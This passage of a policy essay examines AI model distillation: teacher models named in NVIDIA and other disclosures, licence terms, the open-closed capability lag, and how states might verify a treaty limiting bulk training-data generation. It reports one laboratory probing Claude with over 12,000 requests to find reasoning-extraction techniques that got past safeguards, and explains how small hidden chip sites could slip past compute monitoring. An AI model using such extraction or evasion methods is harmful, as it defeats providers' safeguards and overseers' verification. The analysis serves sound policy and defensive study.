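| Muse Glimmer, Meta, August 2026 | Meta's own Muse Spark | Meta announced it |

NVIDIA's disclosure is by far the most detailed. It names the model behind most of its synthetic datasets and often gives the number of examples. The datasets generated only by DeepSeek's models contain about 7.6 million examples. NVIDIA probably used only some of them, since its breakdown by language totals about 9.8 million examples, fewer than all the datasets combined. For an earlier stage of training, a small Qwen model translated a collection of web text that NVIDIA lists at 389.9 billion, presumably tokens. That is close to the top of Lambert's estimate for the total Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February.

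The list also includes closed models. GPT-5.5 wrote one set of mathematics data, and Claude 4 Sonnet filtered about 1.2 million examples of chip-design code that open models had written. The public knows about these uses only because NVIDIA disclosed them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict this kind of use without permission, which NVIDIA may have had.

Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says that data came at the start of the phase, and that most of the computing then went to reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts. Kimi's contribution to the finished model may therefore have been modest.

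In its *Training Data Documentation*, Thinking Machines Lab says only that it "generates and uses synthetic data". Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in it. The document appears to follow a California law that requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

The claims in the Meta case come from unnamed people. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) revealed the Avocado project, and The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* relays Bloomberg's claim that the team was using Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen to train it. "Using" could mean that those models wrote training data or only that they filtered it. If Avocado became Muse Spark, as seems likely, Muse Glimmer may have learned something from Qwen indirectly.

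Nobody discovered any of these cases by testing the finished model. Such a test could even lead to accusations against the wrong company. In one survey, when Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name for itself, it almost always said Claude. A model trained on K2.5's replies might therefore call itself Claude even if its developer never sent Claude a request.

### What the licences allow

| Licence | Models | Position on distillation |
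|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss, Qwen3, GLM-5 | Allowed, and DeepSeek says so expressly for R1 |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | Allowed, but very large products must display Kimi's name |
| Google's Gemma terms | Gemma 1 to 3 | Allowed, but Google's restrictions on use also apply to a student built to perform like Gemma |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences | Meta's models up to mid-2024 | Developers may not use the outputs to improve other companies' language models |
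| Llama 3.1 licence | Meta's models from July 2024 | Allowed, but a published student's name must begin with "Llama" |

Most of the strongest open models of 2026 have permissive licences, so the limits mainly affect older teachers. However, licences that give the developer a share of revenue may bring a new restriction. On an Interconnects podcast, one speaker described them as increasingly common, and Lambert wondered whether they were working for the laboratories that use them. A developer that earns money from each use of its model has more reason to object to a student that replaces it, though its right to object would depend on the licence covering the model's outputs.

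No company appears to have sued anyone for distilling an open-weight model. Meta could hardly enforce its naming rule against a developer who did not disclose using Llama, since Meta has no logs from other people's computers. It could terminate the licence of anyone it caught, but they would still have the model files. Even closed providers, which do have logs, have largely not enforced the bans in their terms, according to Lambert.

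Some large companies follow the licences anyway. NVIDIA describes choosing "open source permissive models" such as gpt-oss-120b to write its reasoning examples. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it cut a public collection of over 97,000 research sessions to about 21,700 because it could not clear the rest of the source material for commercial use. Companies like NVIDIA have customers who ask about licensing, which gives them a reason to be careful that a company hiding its training doesn't have.

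*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Sequoia, points out that an American laboratory may lawfully learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude. This gives American laboratories an incentive to learn from a Chinese model. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's replies, Thinking Machines may have lawfully acquired from Kimi some of what Anthropic accuses Moonshot of taking. The essay understates the American alternatives, since OpenAI's gpt-oss is one of NVIDIA's main teacher models, but gpt-oss is much weaker than the models OpenAI sells.

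### What the blind spot is worth

Even if closed providers blocked every distiller, distillers could still use all of these teachers. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of what perfect detection could achieve.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of comparisons on repeated random samples of the benchmark results. This test is generous, and when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

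For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, giving distillers a teacher they could download. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2.

Four months is probably too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise four months to nearly eight. Later studies listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found lags of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven in a test of visual reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lower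 figure. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, although the best closed model was well ahead of both.

On these figures, a distiller who can use only open teachers is roughly four to eight months behind one who can query the best closed models. That delay matters in a fast-moving business, but it doesn't stop anyone from training.

The estimate assumes that open models would stay as good as they are without closed ones to learn from. Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that if the distillation claims are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, better defences at Anthropic and OpenAI would gradually weaken the open teachers too, and the lag would grow. The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 may be an early sign of this, though it also had other causes.

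Distillation also saves computing, and an open teacher can provide much of that saving. Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

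### What a closed teacher still adds

A closed teacher is most useful in subjects where open models are weak. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* offers the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which he says American laboratories are far ahead. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 3% on it despite its open teachers. A developer entering such a field could do a first round of fine-tuning on solutions from a closed model, and then do a great deal of further work. Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts and says that good prompts are often harder to get than good answers.

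Outside those subjects, Lambert doubts that the strongest teacher is worth the extra effort. The teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two open projects that publish their training recipes, struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers. A smaller model often worked better, and nobody has fully explained why. Lambert's view deserves weight because he has built such models, but it comes from open projects. Anthropic's figures suggest that Alibaba thought Claude's reasoning was worth the effort of over 151 million exchanges.

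### What evidence is left

Detection based on marks left in the student still works in part when the distiller runs the teacher. The distiller can leave out the software that adds a watermark, but outsiders can also run an open teacher and compare it with a suspected student without the provider's help. Chen and Du's laboratory test used an open Qwen model as its teacher, and an independent auditor could repeat it.

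A match would still leave doubt about how the text reached the student. NVIDIA has published much of its fine-tuning data, so a developer could train on DeepSeek's answers without running a DeepSeek model. Most of the licences also allow distillation, so a match would rarely show that anyone had broken a rule.

People inside the company are a better source of evidence. An engineer who set up the teacher knows which model it was and what the outputs were for, and the leak about Avocado shows that insiders sometimes talk. When a laboratory distils its own unreleased model, its employees may be the only source.

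Computing records can show that a large job took place. At 5,000 tokens a second, producing 390 billion tokens would occupy one server for about 900 days, or 90 servers for ten days, although a small model like the one NVIDIA used would be much faster. An investigator with a cloud company's bills could notice a job that size. A nine-day job on one server would be easy to miss. In either case, the bills would not show which model was running or whether anybody trained on its output. The distiller has the file names and job logs that could show this.

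### If the best models stay closed

Some people would say this matters little because the best models stay closed. Lambert has argued on Interconnects that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up". On this view, a developer who distils Qwen can at best build a model about as good as Qwen, and a provider protects what is valuable by guarding its newest model.

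This is a reasonable commercial argument, though weaker than it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Some strong models will also not stay closed. In August 2026 Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which is more capable than Glimmer, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

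The argument is much weaker when the concern is dangerous abilities, because a model doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Any developer can use GLM-5.3 as a teacher.

It also assumes that the distiller is an outsider. OpenAI, Google and Meta can use their own best models as teachers, including unreleased ones, so they face no lag. Anyone trying to detect hidden training has to consider this case, though a provider worried about rivals can ignore it.

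## What the disputes show about detection between states

A government checking whether a rival was keeping an AI agreement would have to consider laboratories that use their own best models as teachers. Almost all the evidence in the distillation disputes comes instead from cases where somebody queried another company's model. It still suggests a hopeful argument about states. Anthropic and OpenAI can't search a rival's offices, yet they noticed traffic from people using false names in another country and traced some of it to named companies. Governments have spies, satellites and inspectors, so they could presumably catch each other doing the same thing.

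Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model. Either country could get around the limit by having a strong model write training data in bulk, because a student with a good teacher needs less computing to reach the same ability. The agreement would therefore have to restrict the bulk generation of training data too, and each side would want to know whether the other was doing it in secret. The company cases are a good guide to their chances only if five things are true of states as well:

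- The country that the cheating harms, or one of its companies, runs the computers where the data is generated.
- The cheater needs a foreign model as its teacher.
- The people involved make mistakes that identify them.
- Whoever catches them says so.
- Other governments believe the accusation.

### Where the logs are

Anthropic had logs of the requests it attributes to Alibaba because they were sent to its own model, Claude, so it did not have to negotiate access. If Alibaba had generated the same text with Qwen in its own data centre, neither Anthropic nor the US government would have had any logs.

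Chinese companies seem to need foreign teacher models at the moment. The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests this, as does the gap of roughly four to eight months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already own the strongest teacher models. An agreement that relied on providers' logs would therefore let the United States catch Chinese companies distilling, but China would learn almost nothing about OpenAI.

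Chinese negotiators would notice this. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said that they naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In this case they would have some reason for suspicion.

An agreement would also reduce the need for foreign teacher models. If it capped how capable models could be, Chinese developers would probably reach the cap before long and then have teachers as good as any that American companies could lawfully sell them. Even before that, a government planning to cheat might accept a slightly weaker domestic teacher to keep its training secret.

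People at state institutions use foreign models when the risk to them is small. In its September report, Anthropic described searching 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science, and argued that providers can see threats that governments can't. That argument probably holds for these scientists, who were only getting around a company's sales ban. A scientist whose government was hiding a treaty violation would have a much stronger reason to avoid Claude.

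### Whether states would make the same mistakes

Carelessness helped to expose most of the accused companies. A state programme could be stricter, and it could use a much smaller team.

Intelligence services make mistakes too. Anthropic attributes one hacking operation to a group that public reporting connects to Russian state espionage, and it knew one operator's online handle. But Anthropic could see this only because the group ran so much of its operation through Claude. A team working on its own computers could make the same mistakes without any outsider noticing.

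Blocking requests also shows cheaters which techniques still work. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

### Accusing another state, and being believed

Companies have commercial reasons to publicise distillation, but governments often have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet about it. In mid-June 2026, Reuters reported that the US was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist. Uren writes that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If the evidence came from spies, a government would have another reason to say little.

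The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so American officials who later suspected Russia of testing a banned cruise missile had to rely on their own intelligence. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but didn't say which missile they meant. Russia denied the charge, asked for proof and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe.

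An American official named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017. A year later, the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had hidden the violation. It had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some purposes, and at short range from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked lawful on its own, but together they revealed a banned weapon, just as the prompts that Anthropic describes became suspicious only when compared with one another.

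In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, more than five years after American officials first raised it. The Dutch government had already told its parliament that it could confirm the violation independently, which probably made the accusation more credible than another American statement would have. Russia never accepted the accusation. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister, but nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. The treaty ended that August.

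An accusation about training data would be harder to prove than one about a missile, because there is nothing to photograph and the evidence might belong to a company. An American ally could ask its own intelligence service about a missile, but it would have to take Anthropic's logs largely on trust. The mistakes in the US agencies' September advisory would make it harder for the ally to trust them.

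Under a treaty, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Alibaba's silence is weak evidence because the company never promised to answer Anthropic's questions. If a government promised to admit inspectors and then kept them out, its refusal would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

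### Four places to generate the data

The table applies the links of proof to a country that secretly generates training data, either by querying somebody else's model or by producing text in bulk with its own. Proof of effect matters less here than in the company disputes, because an agreement could ban the act whether or not it improved the student model.

| Where the data is generated | Evidence of bulk generation | Evidence of who did it | Evidence of training on it | When a rival government could know |
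|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign provider's model | The provider's logs | Account tracing, which may not reach the government behind a company | Usually none, unless the cheater is careless | Within hours at best, often months |
| A domestic provider open to inspectors | The provider's logs, if they are complete | Customer records | Training records, if inspectors may see them | At the next inspection |
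| The country's own model in a declared data centre | Job records and measurements of the chips | Already known | Training records that inspectors can check | At the next inspection, or sooner with devices that mostly don't exist yet |
| The country's own model on undeclared hardware | Staff and intelligence sources | Clear once somebody finds the site | Unexplained text in a declared training run | Perhaps never |

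A foreign provider would be in Anthropic's present position, but would also have to connect the company behind the accounts to that company's government. The US agencies got only as far as "likely with Chinese government awareness". Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government can be expected to notice these sooner than foreign inspectors would, so failing to report one could be a sign of complicity. Under such a requirement, China's internet regulator would have had to tell Washington what it found when it questioned the laboratories Anthropic had accused.

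**A domestic provider.** Alibaba's cloud business presumably keeps many of the same kinds of records as Anthropic, but American inspectors would need permission to search them. With permission, they could run the same detectors that providers use. Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this without exposing customers' conversations. The two sides would load the records onto computers that both had checked and release only a short verdict, such as pass or fail.

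The verdict would depend on how complete and accurate the records were. If a provider deleted exchanges after 30 days, as SpaceXSI does by default, inspectors who came every 90 days would see only the last 30 days of each period. A government that controlled the provider could also have it leave out the guilty accounts. To detect such omissions, inspectors would have to compare the logs with something the provider couldn't edit, such as a trusted measurement of how much work its chips did.

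Inspectors would need to do more than search the logs for dangerous subjects. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a developer achieve dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Inspectors would therefore have to consider all bulk generation, and NVIDIA's public list shows how much of that an ordinary developer does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect that verifying anything about every use of a model would require extensive access and tight security.

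At a declared data centre, inspectors know who runs the site, but generating data would use very little of a large site's capacity. At the earlier estimate of 5,000 tokens a second for an eight-chip server, a site with 1,000 servers could generate 432 billion tokens a day. Generating as many tokens as NVIDIA's largest translated collection contains, about 390 billion, would take less than a day, or 3% of the site's monthly capacity.

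Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power use, for example, and checking that the declared jobs account for all of it. Their proposals mainly cover activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that smaller jobs could go undetected within such sensors' margin of error. Writing 390 billion tokens would take about 7,200 chip-days, or 6% of the 120,000 chip-days that 2,000 chips would provide in 60 days. Baker and colleagues think devices that read the traffic between chips, or security features inside the chips, might reveal small jobs too, but many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

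Proposed international limits on computing wouldn't catch someone generating enough data to distil a model like DeepSeek's R1. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. The lowest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), whose draft treaty would monitor training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations each. Generating the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 would therefore take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a thirtieth of the limit, even if the treaty counted data generation as training.

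Inspectors would have a better chance when the country trained on the data. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep enough records, including records of the training data, for inspectors to rerun parts of the training and check the results against the saved snapshots. If the data included 100 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning, the inspectors could ask which model wrote it and where that model ran.

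Anthropic could never ask Alibaba that question. Inspectors with this kind of access would be in a much stronger position than any company has been to prove that a model's outputs were used in training, which accusers find hardest to show. The cheater could claim to have bought the text or collected it from the web, so the agreement would have to require a declared source for every large dataset.

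**Undeclared hardware.** Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in "H100-equivalents", the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more, which draw at least about 10 megawatts and have distinctive cooling equipment, as long as nobody is deliberately hiding them. In a test, one program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

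A site that generates training data could be far smaller. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. At the same speed as before, they could write 4 billion tokens in about 18 hours and 390 billion in about 72 days. Scher and colleagues' draft would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 such chips, which clearly includes the container, but satellites would be very unlikely to find it. As plain text, the 390 billion tokens would take up about 1.6 terabytes and fit on one portable drive, which somebody could carry to a declared data centre for training.

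Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner. Another hundred untraceable chips would hardly be noticed and, at roughly $30,000 each, would cost about $3 million. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) includes financial intelligence among its methods, but a purchase of that size would be hard to spot in a large country's bank records.

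### Whistleblowers and spies

People may be the best source of information about a hidden site. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes partly because they need no new technology, but say their success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each accomplice had a 2% chance of reporting the project each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about 98% with 200 accomplices and 18% with ten. Running a container of chips takes fewer than 200 people. An engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners could also face prison, a much greater risk than people took by talking about Meta's Avocado.

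*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects. It also suggests that leaders publicly declare that taking part in such projects is a serious offence, even under a superior's orders. The declaration would probably help most in countries where people believed it.

The same paper recommends reading published research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does. Reuters learned a good deal about Chinese distillation this way. But according to the paper, the method will probably work mainly against people who aren't hiding, so it probably wouldn't find the project in the container.

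Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the suspect's permission. Scher and colleagues borrow a rule from Cold War arms-control treaties that lets each side monitor the other with satellites and intercepted signals, and forbids either from interfering with that monitoring. Satellites would be little use for detecting a single container, but intercepted messages between its operators could reveal a lot. The September advisory, including its mistakes, may rest partly on such messages.

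### How soon anyone would know

Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA aim to detect a diversion of weapons-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, roughly the time a state would need to turn it into a bomb. For training data, the equivalent period is the time from the start of a distillation campaign to a finished model.

| Case | When the traffic ran | First accusation | Delay after the traffic ended |
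|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft on DeepSeek | Autumn 2024 | January 2025, in the press | A few months |
| Anthropic on Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 10 September 2026 | More than four months |
| Anthropic on Alibaba | 22 April to at least the end of July 2026 | 10 June 2026, in a letter to senators | None, since the traffic continued |
| OpenAI on people associated with Moonshot | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 64 days |

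Companies often wait before publishing, so these delays are longer than the time they took to notice the campaigns. Anthropic hasn't said when it first noticed each one, but it reportedly often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start.

At its alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have collected up to 250,000 exchanges in the two hours before a ban. Suppose its suppliers took a day to replace the accounts after each ban. At 1,000 to 10,000 tokens an exchange, it would reach Epoch's 4 billion tokens in two to 17 days, even if Anthropic caught it every time.

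Collecting 4 billion tokens would take less time without quick bans. At the June letter's average of 640,000 exchanges a day, it would take 15 hours to six days. That campaign ran for 45 days before Anthropic wrote the letter. Banning a pool of accounts didn't end the campaign, though Anthropic doesn't say exactly how soon the traffic resumed.

Training the student model gives the accuser some extra time to detect distillation, but perhaps not much. If the US government is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot finished the model about five weeks after it first queried Fable 5. At that pace, inspectors who came every 90 days would usually arrive after the model was finished.

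Late detection would still help, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat, and its rival can respond to a breach by ignoring the limits too. But a breach is hard to undo. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched both sides destroy their missiles, whereas a government that agreed to delete a dataset could keep a copy, and deleting the data would not remove what the student model had learned from it.

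### Distillation in the talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments don't appear to have discussed distillation in their AI talks. Earlier talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

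In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents, and he kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After the US-China leaders' summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

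Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists ways of testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and a direct channel for serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention distillation, though the leaders may have discussed it privately.

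The US has raised distillation with China elsewhere, including in Chengdu in July, but mostly as a complaint about theft. The two governments are far from an agreement that would need inspectors. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Shenzhen summit.

The incident channel could still be useful practice for handling distillation complaints. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A complaint about distillation would need almost the same arrangements. Anthropic could give Washington details of, say, 50 accounts, and Washington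 could pass them to Beijing, which could find out who ran them. The request would at least test whether Chinese officials meant what they said in Chengdu about being open to acting against theft.

Others doubt that the two governments will go much further. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows.
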